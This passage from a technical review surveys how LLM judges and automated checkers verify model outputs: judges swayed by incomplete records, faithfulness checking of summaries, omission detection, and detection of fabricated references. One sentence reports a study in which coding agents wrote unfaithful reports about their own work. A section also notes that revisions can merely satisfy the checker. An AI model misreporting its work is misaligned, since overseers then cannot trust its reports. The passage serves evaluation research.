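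*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested what happens when that record has gaps. The researchers chose 48 internet standards documents that newer ones had replaced, using a field whose publisher keeps an exact list of replacements. Each question asked which document specified something on a certain date, and the answer to be checked cited the old document. The judges saw both documents' titles, dates and abstracts, but the researchers had removed any sentences in the abstracts that revealed the replacement.

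With a correct record, the four judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 outdated citations. A simple lookup in the record would have caught all 48. The researchers then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so that it listed 24 of the old documents as still in force. The judges caught this many of those 24:

| Judge | Documents only | Documents and incomplete record | The same, with a warning that the record is incomplete |
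|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the incomplete record than with no record. When judges missed an error, they usually passed the answer without comment. Changing the record's wording from "in force" to the accurate "no replacement recorded" didn't restore the judges' detection rate. The drop also appeared when the researchers deleted a different random half of the record.

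Relying on the record wasn't unreasonable, since the judges had no indication that it had gaps, and it also prevented false alarms. The test included 48 old documents that newer ones had amended but not replaced. With only the documents, the judges wrongly called 6 to 9 of these outdated. A correct record cut that to 4 for Claude and to none for the others. The warning brought back most of the false alarms for every judge except Gemma, so it seems to have made the judges ignore the record instead of weighing it against the documents.

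Based on these counts, it would probably be better to run the lookup and the judge separately and never show the judge the record. The lookup would catch the 24 replacements that the incomplete record still lists. Gemini or GPT-5.5, reading only the documents, would catch 23 of the other 24, for a total of 47 out of 48. When given both the documents and the incomplete record, Gemini caught 25 of the 48 and GPT-5.5 caught 33. Separate checks would also raise six to nine false alarms, nearly all on amended documents. A developer could have a person review the cases that only the judge flags.

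These numbers come from one fairly easy collection. In 33 of the 48 pairs, the new document had almost the same title as the old one. Given only the documents, Claude caught 7 of the other 15 replacements and Gemma caught 2. An amendment to a contract may look nothing like the original, so a judge could do much worse on contracts.

### Coverage, freshness and access

When a filter looks up claims, the available evidence often limits it more than the checker does. Suppose a database covers 70% of a generator's claims, the checker catches 95% of the errors among those, and the filter passes any claim it can't find. If errors are equally common among covered and uncovered claims, the filter catches 0.70 × 0.95, or about 67%, of all errors. A perfect checker would raise this to 70%, while extending the database to 90% of claims would raise it to about 86% with the original checker.

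Flagging every claim missing from the database would catch more errors, but it would also flag 30% of the correct claims. The filter should therefore return "not found" as a separate result from "contradicted". Otherwise a missing entry looks like an error. This is a serious problem for references because databases lack some real papers.

A source can cover an obscure subject well. Lottery numbers were the hardest of the facts that Davidson and colleagues tested, because few people write about old draws, but New York State publishes the winning numbers back to 2002, and one query finds them. Text collections can have more gaps than they seem to. When Kwon and colleagues used a model to trace how the supplied passages led to each answer, it found no complete path for 3% to 14% of the validation questions, depending on the question set, though it may have missed some paths that existed.

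Checking whether evidence is current requires the dates of both the claim and the evidence. A record of which documents have been replaced should also include the date through which it is complete. If the record was last updated in June, a lookup of a document's status as of September should return "unknown", because the record is most likely to lack the latest changes.

Sometimes the evidence exists but the checker can't reach it. A regulator may have this year's inspection report but not have published it. A search will then return last year's report, and nothing in that document will show that it is out of date. A better model wouldn't help. The developer has to get access to the regulator's list of inspections, or release the answer with the date of the report it relies on.

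## Checking summaries

When a checker judges a summary, it usually has the evidence in the source document. If a summary of a forty-page report gives the wrong opening year for a factory, the correct year is somewhere in the report. The checker still has to find it, and the developer has to decide how far the summary may go beyond what the report states.

### From one summary to many small checks

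Most checkers work in four steps. Suppose a summary includes the sentence "The factory opened in 1962 and is the region's largest employer":

1. A program splits the summary into sentences, or a model splits it into separate claims, here one about the year and one about employment.
2. A search finds the passages in the report that bear on each claim.
3. A model judges whether those passages support the claim.
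4. A rule combines the verdicts. Usually the summary counts as faithful only if every claim passes.

Models rarely garble a text when they split it into claims. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), researchers checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from long answers. One claim misstated the answer, 13 were unclear without the surrounding text, and the model left out 3 others. But splitting can hide an error in how two claims fit together. *STORYSUMM* (Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues, 2024) describes a story in which a man turns a woman down and his husband calls her "Karen". In the summary, one man does both. A checker that judges "A man turned her down" and "A man called her Karen" separately will pass both.

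Searching for evidence causes more trouble, at least in long documents. For *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) hired 14 people to check model-written summaries of 26 recent works of fiction that they had already read. The readers judged 3,158 claims, and the researchers tested checkers on 723 claims about seven of the books. They scored the checkers by F1 on unfaithful claims, the harmonic mean of the detection rate and flag precision. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.25 with five passages from a keyword search and 0.39 with the whole book. Claude 3 Opus scored 0.58 with the whole book. GPT-4 Turbo scored only 0.26 with quotations that the human readers had picked as evidence, probably because the quotations were too short to show the context.

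Half of the unfaithful claims required indirect reasoning to refute. Some, such as a claim that a book's narrative is non-linear, don't depend on any single passage, so a keyword search can't find one that settles them, even with newer models. The models tested date from early 2024 and only 69 of the claims were unfaithful, so today's scores could be quite different.

The strict rule for combining verdicts increases false alarms. If a checker wrongly flags 5% of faithful sentences, and these mistakes are independent, the rule will flag 40% of faultless ten-sentence summaries. *Factored Verification* (George and Stuhlmüller, 2023) multiplied the probabilities of the separate claims, which has a similar effect. Ten claims with a probability of 0.95 each give the summary a probability of 0.60. Filtering sentences individually avoids this problem.

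### When a sentence needs outside knowledge

A claim is often hardest to judge when it goes only slightly beyond the document. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) introduces VeriGray, a test set that labels such cases separately. In its definitions, D is the document, s is a sentence in the summary, and E is knowledge of the world from outside the document, not counting knowledge of the language itself. The symbol ⊨ means "implies", and ¬s means that s is false.

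| Label | Definition | Share of sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly supported | D ⊨ s, and D states everything in s in equivalent words | 61% |
| Implicitly supported | D ⊨ s, but D doesn't state everything in s | 13% |
| Contradicting | D ⊨ ¬s | about 3% |
| Fabricated | D implies neither s nor ¬s, and D and E together don't imply s | 12% |
| Out-Dependent | D alone doesn't imply s, but D and E together do | 9% |
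| Ambiguous | Different readings lead to different labels | under 1% |

The few remaining sentences state no facts. In the researchers' main example of an Out-Dependent sentence, the document says the golfer Jack Nicklaus first wore a green jacket in 1963 and collected his sixth in 1986. The summary says he won the Masters Tournament six times, which follows only if the reader knows that the Masters winner receives a green jacket.

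A summary sentence that correctly added Nicklaus's birthplace would also be Out-Dependent if the birthplace weren't in the document. A developer might well accept the reading of "green jacket" but reject the birthplace, so a filter may need a finer rule than VeriGray's.

VeriGray has 2,044 sentences from 412 summaries. About 15% of the sentences are unfaithful, but the rate varies from 3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 32% for the small model Qwen3-8B. Of GPT-5's sentences, 6% were unfaithful and another 16% were grey, meaning Out-Dependent or ambiguous. The documents came from an older test set of passages selected because checkers disagreed on them, so summaries of ordinary documents may contain fewer unfaithful and grey sentences.

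Ding and colleagues first tested checkers only on sentences that were clearly faithful or unfaithful:

| Checker | Balanced accuracy | Detection rate | Flag precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with retrieval | 83.6% | 72.0% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5 | 82.5% | 71.0% | 69.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.3% | 64.7% | 68.1% |
| Lynx 70B, trained as a checker | 66.1% | 38.7% | 54.2% |
| MiniCheck 7B, trained as a checker | 60.8% | 25.7% | 55.4% |
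| DeepSeek-V3 | 60.4% | 21.3% | 90.1% |

The best checker missed 28% of the errors, and ambiguity can't explain this because the test left out the grey cases. The trained checkers did much worse, although an earlier, smaller version of MiniCheck had roughly matched GPT-4 in tests by MiniCheck's own developers. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 caught three times as many errors as DeepSeek-V3.

Retrieval added little here, partly because the test excluded the sentences it was meant to help with. It drew on web pages that the annotators had saved while labelling those sentences, whereas a live search would have to find such pages first.

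In a second test, which included the grey cases, the prompted models identified few of the ambiguous or Out-Dependent sentences, and mostly labelled the Out-Dependent ones as faithful. Retrieval made GPT-5 more precise when it labelled sentences Out-Dependent, but didn't help it find more of them.

We can use these results to separate two kinds of failure. In 1,000 sentences with VeriGray's proportions, 150 are unfaithful and 90 are Out-Dependent. GPT-5 with retrieval would miss 42 of the unfaithful sentences, and a better checker could catch those regardless of the developer's rule on outside knowledge. If that rule requires everything to come from the document, the Out-Dependent sentences are also errors. If the checker passed even half of them, it would miss another 45 errors, more than the 42 unfaithful sentences.

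A better checker would also help with part of this second problem, because GPT-5 often failed to detect that "won the Masters" relies on outside knowledge. But the developer has to decide whether to allow that knowledge, and a checker can't apply that decision unless the criterion states it.

Ding and colleagues also tested passing only the sentences that a filter rated as faithful with the highest confidence. As they raised the threshold from "Out-Dependent" to "explicitly supported", the share of unfaithful sentences among those passed fell steadily. GPT-5 with retrieval brought it below 4% while still passing over 60% of sentences. Many summary sentences are close paraphrases, which a model can approve fairly safely. The remaining sentences, up to 40%, would still need a person or another check.

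Only two graduate students labeled VeriGray, and the second reviewed the first one's labels. They also reconsidered clear-cut labels whenever any of five models disagreed. GPT-5 was one of the five, which may have biased the labels towards its verdicts.

GPT-5 is no longer among the strongest models, and newer ones probably miss fewer plain errors. A related task gives some evidence that checkers can improve. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of 435 reports that coding agents wrote about their own work. A new detector caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, compared with 60% for an existing method, and 91% of its flags were correct, compared with 79% for the existing method.

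### Benign and questionable errors

VeriGray took its documents from *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), whose labels depend more on the reader. *FaithBench* calls an unsupported statement "benign" if common sense, logic or world knowledge backs it and a reader would accept or welcome it. A statement is "questionable" if people might disagree about whether it is an error, and "unwanted" if it is a clear error that isn't benign.

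How good a generator looks depends on which error labels are counted. Unwanted errors appeared in 49% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summaries, the fourth-lowest rate of ten models. When questionable and benign errors were also counted, the rate was 84%, which tied for seventh. These rates apply only to unusually difficult passages.

The grey labels also lowered agreement between annotators. After annotators had discussed their disagreements, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.75 for the clear labels and 0.58 when "questionable" was a separate category. In the first round, alpha was as low as 0 for some of the material.

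Ding and colleagues argue that FaithBench's definitions are too subjective for annotators to apply consistently, and Bao and colleagues concede that agreement on the grey labels was low. But not all of Ding and colleagues' examples are convincing. In one, a document says that Turkey insists a Russian jet ignored warnings to leave "its airspace", and the summary says the warnings concerned Syrian airspace. FaithBench's annotators unanimously labelled this unwanted. Ding and colleagues call it ambiguous because "its" has two readings, but most readers would surely take it to mean Turkey's.

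VeriGray's "Out-Dependent" label records where the support for a sentence comes from, while "benign" records whether a reader would mind the addition. VeriGray's label is easier to apply because annotators can look up the support. But someone deciding whether to release the sentence also needs to know what its readers would accept.

The best checker on FaithBench, GPT-4 Turbo, had a balanced accuracy of only 58%, where guessing would get 50%. Bao and colleagues selected summaries on which popular checkers disagreed, so this result doesn't show how well checkers in 2024 did on ordinary summaries. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) later reached 72% on FaithBench, using a different prompting method and a model with only 7 billion parameters.

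Rewording the summary can remove some grey cases. *Is the Top Still Spinning?* (Subbiah, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a summary in which aliens abduct a character, although the story mentions only strange figures. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet reword claims like this to match the story more closely. The share of claims that all three annotators agreed on rose by 21 percentage points.

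People also write sentences that are neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. In the same study, annotators all agreed on 76% of claims in summaries by graduate students and 73% in summaries by models, a difference that could be due to chance. Rewording such sentences has a drawback, however, because some readers want a summary to interpret the story.

### How far to trust the human labels

Many test sets have only one human label for each whole summary. In principle, a single unfaithful sentence makes the summary unfaithful. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, tested whether annotators apply this rule.

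Five open-weight models scored every sentence of the summaries in four test sets, giving 1 for faithful and 0 for unfaithful. The researchers then combined each summary's scores by taking either the minimum, as the strict rule requires, or the average. A three-sentence summary with one error gets 0 with the minimum and 0.67 with the average. If annotators follow the strict rule and the models are accurate enough, the minimum should correlate better with the human labels.

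The average correlated better for all five models on two test sets and for three of the five on the other two. The researchers also reviewed a sample of summaries labeled "faithful" in which all five models had flagged the same sentence. Of 78 such sentences, 61 were unfaithful.

The two test sets with the most consistent results also have weaknesses. In one, more than half of the sampled units were fragments or otherwise unclear because the software had split the text badly. The other, HaluEval, pairs each document with two summaries, one of which contains a subtle error. Its "faithful" labels may reflect how a summary was produced and be a poor guide to how an annotator would read it. Either way, the labels contain real errors, but annotators' averaging may not have caused all of them.

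The pattern also appeared within single sentences. Zhang and colleagues used two more test sets in which people had labelled each sentence, and they had a model split each sentence into about five claims. The average again correlated better with the human labels in every comparison. A review of 20 suspicious sentences confirmed nine errors. One sentence said that a resolution had passed unanimously, while the source said only that "the ayes have it". Another called a disease "rare" when the source didn't. If medical references confirm that it is rare, VeriGray's annotators would label that sentence Out-Dependent, so some of these errors are really grey cases.

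Even careful sentence-by-sentence labelling can miss plain errors. For StorySumm, three hired annotators judged every sentence in 96 summaries of short stories. They agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.85, and 63.5% of the summaries counted as faithful under their labels. The researchers then added to the labels errors they had found themselves and errors other annotators had found with suggestions from GPT-4, which lowered the share of faithful summaries to 37.5%. The original annotators had agreed partly because they had overlooked the same details, which were obvious once someone pointed them out.

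The model-based checkers tested in 2024 were unreliable on StorySumm. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Mixtral passed between 71% and 97% of the summaries when asked for one verdict on a whole summary. The best automatic method split each summary into claims and had GPT-4 judge them one at a time. Its balanced accuracy was 67% against the original labels and 65% against the fuller labels.

Crowdworkers can miss errors or mark errors that aren't there. Before choosing their annotators, Subbiah and colleagues tried workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, who passed 97% of the StorySumm summaries. In *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) paid 124 crowdworkers to mark errors in short, model-written descriptions of hotels. Only 24% of the workers passed the attention checks. In-house experts reviewed 60 of the marked errors and found that 32 weren't errors. The researchers suspect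 that workers marked whatever they couldn't quickly find in the longer source text.

Models did no better at marking the hotel errors. GPT-4o flagged far too much, often for nonsensical reasons, while o3-mini flagged very little, but accurately. On a separate set of 120 descriptions with about 20 human judgements each, counting the words that a description shared with its source gave a correlation of 0.63 with those judgements, compared with 0.67 for the best trained model. Word counting takes little compute, but the score would hardly change if a summary turned "no sea view" into "sea view".

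Most of the hotel errors were also minor. Of the 28 real errors among the 60, the experts thought only two might damage the company's reputation or lead a guest to demand compensation. A developer who weighted every unfaithful sentence equally would miss the difference between minor and serious errors.

### Correcting what the checker flags

A filter can also send flagged sentences back to the generator for revision. George and Stuhlmüller tested this in 2023 at the research company Elicit. Models answered 200 research questions, each by summarising the abstracts of eight papers. A model then compared every sentence with the abstracts the sentence cited and wrote a critique of each one it found unsupported. The generator used these critiques to revise the summary. A sentence counted as an error if the abstracts didn't support it, even if other sources did, so VeriGray's Out-Dependent sentences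 would count as errors here.

The method counted an average of 1.26 errors per GPT-4 summary before revision and 0.69 after. George and Stuhlmüller checked about 100 verdicts by hand. They agreed with every "supported" verdict but only 66% of the "unsupported" ones, so they reduced their estimates by a third, to 0.84 and 0.46. Many of the errors were so subtle that the two researchers would probably have missed them without the model's critiques, which fits the results of OpenAI's 2022 study of critiques.

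The same method guided the corrections and counted the errors that remained. A revision that merely satisfied the checker would therefore look like an improvement. George and Stuhlmüller reduced this problem by averaging over GPT-4 and ChatGPT in both roles, but the average still includes cases in which one model did both jobs. Their separate figures show how much this matters:

| Summaries and critiques | Change in errors, counted by the model that wrote the critiques | Change in errors, counted by the other model |
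|---|---|---|
| Summaries by GPT-4, critiques by ChatGPT | −56% | −23% |
| Summaries by ChatGPT, critiques by GPT-4 | −49% | −12% |
| Summaries and critiques by ChatGPT | −32% | +10% |

In every row, most or all of the improvement disappears when the other model counts the errors. Some of it may still be real, because GPT-4 was the stronger model and may have fixed errors that ChatGPT didn't detect. That explanation doesn't work for ChatGPT's critiques of its own summaries, since GPT-4 found slightly more errors after those revisions than before. People would have to check the revised summaries to settle how much GPT-4's critiques helped.

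The critiques at least worked better than asking GPT-4 for general feedback on its whole summary. Revising the summary using the general feedback raised the number of detected errors from 1.55 to 2.13.

### What a faithful summary can leave out

Suppose a report says that sales rose 4% and that the auditors doubt the figure. A summary that mentions only the rise is faithful but misleading. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) points out that an omission leaves no text in the summary for a checker to inspect. A filter can even cause an omission by wrongly flagging and deleting a sentence about the auditors, and every remaining sentence will still pass.

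Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, measured how well models notice omissions in medical notes. They listed the facts in each consultation's transcript and prepared a note containing them. They made flawed copies of the note, each with one fact removed or some content added or altered. A checker that reads the transcript should rate the flawed copy lower than the original. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, eight checker designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content and 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions.

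Rewording the instructions and taking votes didn't fix this. The researchers got better results by having a model list the facts in the transcript and look for each one in the note, which replaces a vague question about what is missing with many specific ones. One version flagged 37% of the notes with omissions and 6% of the complete notes, while a more cautious version flagged 25% and 3%. Both versions still missed most omissions, especially when another part of the note repeated the missing fact.

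These are clear failures, because the researchers had confirmed that each fact was missing from its proper place. People seem to do better at catching omissions. Fox and colleagues cite a separate study in which physicians caught them about as often as other errors.

Deciding which omissions matter is less clear-cut, since every summary leaves something out. When two models graded the importance of the same medical details without written guidance, their agreement (kappa) was 0.18. A different pair of models, grading a larger set of details with a written rubric, had a kappa of 0.66. The comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that a developer should write down which kinds of fact a summary must include, such as allergies and medication changes.

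Another approach is to learn what matters from existing summaries. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to predict which sentences in a patient's records clinicians would include in their own summaries. The system then flags important sentences that a model-written summary doesn't cover. The trained model predicted the clinicians' choices better than a prompted model did, and checking a summary cost 3 to 13 cents.

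A system like this will also learn the clinicians' oversights. When Fox and colleagues audited 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections, every note differed materially from the transcript of its consultation. In one of the collections, missing facts made up 56% of the discrepancies.

Emphasis is even harder to check. In FABLES, readers commented that important content was missing from 52% to 85% of summaries, depending on the model that wrote them, and that 19% to 46% put too much emphasis on some point. Claude 3 Opus had the highest share of faithful claims, at 91%, but at least a fifth of its summaries put too much emphasis on the book's ending. The figures on omissions and emphasis come from free-form comments, so they miss anything readers didn't think to mention. FABLES didn't test whether a model could find the same problems. A program could measure how much of a summary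 each chapter gets, but chapters don't all deserve equal space.

Making a summary suit its readers can conflict with strict faithfulness. *Faithful by Design* (2026) examined summaries of clinical trials written for three audiences, including patients. A single annotator scored 51 outputs from 1 to 3 on six aspects of faithfulness, and unsupported claims were the worst problem, with an average score of 1.55. No audience got consistently more faithful summaries, but those for patients tended to score slightly lower on unsupported claims, as one would expect if plain language requires more paraphrase and inference. For example, a patient may need an explanation that high creatinine can be a sign of kidney trouble, which the trial report omits because its readers are expected to know it. A strict checker would flag that explanation, but a fully faithful summary without it could be of little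 use to the patient.

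## Checking that a cited work exists

A filter can check whether each cited work exists before anyone checks whether it supports the claim. This criterion is less clear than it seems. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) states that a cited reference "exists or it does not", but a reference can be partly wrong even when the work it describes is real.

### Looking up a reference

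Suppose a draft cites a paper called "Attention Is All You Want". The real paper, a well-known one on language models, is "Attention Is All You Need". Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, a test of reference checkers, use this example. A typical check has five steps:

1. A program splits the reference into title, authors, venue (the journal or conference), year and any identifier, such as a DOI, the permanent code that many publishers give a paper.
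2. The program looks up the identifier. If the draft gives the right DOI, this finds the real paper, so a checker that stopped here would pass the reference.
3. The program searches several databases for the title, because many references have no identifier. More than half of the correct references in HALLMARK lack a DOI.
4. It compares the title, authors, venue and year with the closest record. Here the last word of the title differs.
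5. A rule turns the comparison into a verdict.

The rule has to separate a work that no database lists from a lookup that failed. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, an audit of orthodontic advice from language models, labels these "non-retrievable" and "not assessed", and doesn't treat either as proof of fabrication. Failed lookups can be common. When Kim and colleagues fixed their access keys and slowed their requests, the share of references with at least one unfinished lookup fell from 53.7% to 10.0%.

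Web addresses need a further check, because a dead link may once have worked. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) uses the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, to tell dead links from invented ones. Database records also occasionally conflict. *Validation, Calibration and Transparency, More than Accuracy*, a medical review, audited its own 145 references and found only one discrepancy, a page number that differed between PubMed and Crossref.

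### Real papers with wrong details

*Fabricated citations*, an audit in The Lancet by Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026), calls a reference fabricated only if its title corresponds to no existing publication. One paper cited "Depression and anxiety in young adults with ID", which the audit considered a probable reference error because it corresponds to a real, much longer title that spells out "intellectual disabilities".

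Other definitions are broader. The machine-learning conference ICML gave its 2026 area chairs, who oversee the reviewers, a list of faults that do and don't make a reference "hallucinated". Several of its answers differ from HALLMARK's labels:

| Fault | HALLMARK | ICML 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No work has a similar title | Hallucinated | Hallucinated |
| The venue doesn't exist | Hallucinated | Hallucinated |
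| The title is off by a word or two | Hallucinated | Not hallucinated |
| The venue is real but wrong | Hallucinated | Not hallucinated |
| The authors are those of another paper | Hallucinated | Not hallucinated |

ICML excuses swapped author lists because they are a common error in BibTeX, the software many researchers use to format references, but it counts a reference as hallucinated if the list adds people who didn't write the paper. Someone who sees three wrong names may not be able to tell which rule applies. ICML expects such "grey area" cases and tells area chairs to take them to a more senior colleague.

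Preprints cause a different problem. If a journal later publishes a preprint, both versions are real, and they can differ in title, authors and year. If a database has only the preprint, a correct reference to the journal version looks the same as a false claim that a journal published it. A better definition wouldn't help, because the checker lacks the evidence to distinguish the two.

### What HALLMARK measured

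HALLMARK came out in July 2026 and has been updated since. It has 2,526 references, of which 1,036 are correct. The rest have faults of 14 types. Kim and colleagues made most of the faulty references by altering real ones, for example by inserting an invalid DOI or another paper's authors. Language models wrote some of the others, and 108 came from real incidents.

The main comparison tested 13 checkers on 1,119 of the references. One was a program that only looked up DOIs, and the others were language models working from memory. False-alarm rates ranged from 4.3% to 70.2%. Most models caught nearly all the easy faults, such as a publication year in the future, but had trouble detecting faults that require exact knowledge of a paper to spot. GPT-5.1 caught 45% of the swapped author lists and 58% of the slightly altered titles.

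Fabricated references are rare in real submissions, so false alarms determine much of a checker's value. Suppose a conference has 10,000 references to check and 2% are fabricated, the rate that Kim and colleagues consider realistic. That is 200 fabricated references and 9,800 real ones:

| Checker | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Fabricated references flagged | Real references flagged | Flag precision |
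|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup only | 21.8% | 4.3% | 44 | 421 | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 95 | 490 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% | 181 | 1,509 | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 182 | 6,880 | 3% |

Gemini flags about 585 references. At two minutes each, a person could review them in about 20 hours and would find 95 fabricated ones. Reviewing DeepSeek's 7,062 flags would take 235 hours, and checking all 10,000 references would take 333 hours. DeepSeek detects almost twice as many fabrications as Gemini, but the references it flags are barely more likely to be fabricated than references picked at random. Opus detects as many fabrications as DeepSeek with less than a quarter of the flags, and 86 more than Gemini with about 1,100 more flags.

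These rates can change with the prompt and over time. In a smaller test with 150 references, a shorter prompt cut GPT-5.1's false-alarm rate from 58% to 21%, but its detection rate also fell, from 91% to 72%. Opus's false-alarm rate rose from 7.2% in May to 15.4% in September under the same model name, prompt and settings. A developer who uses a hosted model therefore has to keep retesting it.

### Why database lookups raised false alarms

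Database access helped the models catch more fabrications, but false alarms remained a problem. With up to five lookups per reference, GPT-5.1's detection rate rose from 84% to 97%, but its false-alarm rate also rose, from 41% to 48%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's false alarms more than tripled.

The models tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no record of it. But every database lacks some real papers. If each of three databases independently lacks a random 10% of them, flagging papers missing from any database will flag 27% of real papers, while flagging only those missing from all three will flag 0.1%. In practice, the gaps overlap more than this, but the difference can still be large. When Kim and colleagues applied both rules to the same lookups, false alarms were 73% with the first rule and 5% with the second.

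Their two-stage design avoids most of these false alarms. First, a program called bibtex-updater compares the reference with database records and returns "verified", "hallucinated" or "uncertain". A language model then investigates only the uncertain references, with up to five lookups each. If neither stage reaches a verdict, the system flags the reference. With Sonnet 4.6 as the second stage, the system caught 99.0% of faulty references with 3.7% false alarms. If 2% of references were faulty, 35% of its flags would be right.

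That result is probably too favourable, because Kim and colleagues developed bibtex-updater alongside the benchmark. The benchmark's types of fault partly match the program's checks. The researchers also included a correct reference only after finding its title in at least two databases, which favours any checker that relies on databases. They therefore treat the result as an upper bound and leave it out of their ranking.

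The design did worse outside machine learning. On biomedical papers from 2021 to 2023, bibtex-updater gave uncertain results for 71% of the correct references. The two stages together still caught 97.5% of the faulty references, but they also flagged 18.9% of the correct ones. If 2% of references were faulty, fewer than one flag in ten would be right.

Showing the program's findings to a model worked poorly. bibtex-updater caught 98.5% of swapped author lists on its own, but GPT-5.1 caught only 47.8% with those findings in its prompt, because it often dismissed the mismatches as database quirks. The judges that Shah and colleagues tested made the opposite mistake, but keeping the lookup separate from the model would be safer there too.

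### New papers and shared mistakes

A model working from memory can't recognise a paper published after its training data ends. On papers from 2024 and 2025, GPT-5.1's false alarms rose from 41% to 76%, and eight of the twelve models flagged 60% to 89% of the real papers. Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, which had the most recent training data, flagged only 7% and 12%. On biomedical papers from 2026, Opus flagged 95%, and none of the eleven models tested flagged fewer.

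In 89% of the false alarms on the 2026 papers, the model's stated reason was that the date was in the future or beyond its training data. A program can rule out the first reason by comparing the paper's date with today's. Kim and colleagues also tried reminding models when their training data ended. This reduced false alarms on recent papers, mostly because the models gave no verdict. That is useful if the filter then looks the paper up, although databases can also be slow to add new papers.

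Taking a majority vote among models doesn't help if they make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues initially mislabelled some real papers as fabricated, then corrected the labels by searching databases. They asked Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge 52 of these real papers and 80 fabricated references from real incidents. The majority was right on 97.5% of the fabricated references but only 17 of the 52 real papers (32.7%). A developer who relied on this vote for labels would have repeated most of the original mistakes.

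The 52 papers were harder to check than average, because someone had already mistaken them for fabrications. The researchers also counted "uncertain" as "fabricated", which probably lowered the second figure. They have not yet measured how well people agree on these references.

### The definition changes the winner

Four of HALLMARK's 14 types describe works that a reader could find, such as a real paper with the wrong venue or a preprint cited as a conference paper. They make up about a quarter of the faulty references. Kim and colleagues scored 20 checkers under three definitions, using the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for guessing:

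| Checker | All 14 types are errors | The four types are left out | Flags on the four types are false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage design | 0.941 | 0.936 | 0.668 |
| bibtex-updater alone | 0.738 | 0.845 | 0.688 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.743 | 0.767 | 0.569 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.700 | 0.748 | 0.573 |

Under the third definition, bibtex-updater overtakes the two-stage design because it flags only 60% of the references with these four faults in their details, while the two-stage design flags 99%. Opus also moves slightly ahead of Sonnet. Each checker's verdicts are the same in every column.

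Which column to use depends on the purpose of the check. A copy editor wants to fix every wrong detail, while a conference deciding whether to reject a paper needs to know whether it cites a work that doesn't exist. Even the second and third columns don't fully match the conference's purpose, because Kim and colleagues describe the other ten types as works that don't exist but made some of them by changing one detail of a real paper. Some "near-miss" titles differ from the real ones only in a missing hyphen or in British versus American spelling, and ICML would not call those references hallucinated. A conference can still rescore the checkers under its own rules, because the researchers released a label for every type.

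### What two large audits found

Zhao and colleagues audited 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. They searched for each title in a combined index of Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex and found no match for 4.9%. Most of these were not fabrications. A language model removed non-academic sources, which lowered the unmatched share to 2.33%, and then repaired badly parsed titles, which lowered it to 1.54%. They then searched Google Scholar for the references that were still unmatched.

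They estimated how many of the remaining references were fabricated, without trying to decide which ones. The unmatched share had been fairly stable until late 2022, so they treated that level as the normal rate of parsing errors and database gaps, and attributed the later excess to language models. By August 2025, the excess was 0.39% of references on the preprint server arXiv, 0.27% in the biomedical archive PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, a repository for social science. They estimated 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025, assuming the trend continued to the end of the year.

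Subtracting the earlier level works only if ordinary errors stayed as common as before. If authors began citing more reports that the databases lack, the estimate would count some of them as hallucinated. But the excess was larger in fields and papers with more signs of AI-written text, which supports the researchers' explanation. They consider their estimate a lower bound because they looked only for non-existent titles.

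Topaz and colleagues instead tried to identify individual fabrications. They compared each of 97.1 million references that had a PubMed number with the record for that number. A program and then a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, removed mismatches caused by parsing or formatting. The researchers searched four databases for the remaining references and called a reference fabricated only if none of them had it. They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. About one paper in 2,828 had a fabricated reference in 2023, compared with one in 277 in early 2026. These figures come from the original letter, for which The Lancet later published an erratum.

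Three reviewers checked 500 entries without seeing the system's verdicts. They found that 91% of its flags were correct, and agreement among the reviewers had a kappa of 0.71. If that precision holds for all 4,046 flagged references, about 364 were false alarms, or one for every 270,000 references checked. Interviewed in *AI催生生物医学科研危机* (林, 2026), Topaz called false alarms the hardest technical problem, since even a tiny error rate produces a great many of them at this scale. Topaz started the project after an AI tool inserted a false reference into a commentary. Topaz missed it when checking the references, and a journal editor caught it.

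The Lancet audit didn't measure how many fabricated references it missed, and the number could be large. In late 2025 it found about 51 per 10,000 papers, or roughly 0.013% of the references it checked. Zhao and colleagues' estimate for the same archive is about 20 times higher. A likely reason is that the Lancet audit skipped many fabricated references because an invented paper has no PubMed number of its own. Zhao and colleagues' estimate may also include some real works. Both audits found a sharp rise from mid-2024, but neither can show whether training encourages models to invent references, which is discussed in "Filtering many samples and training against the filter".

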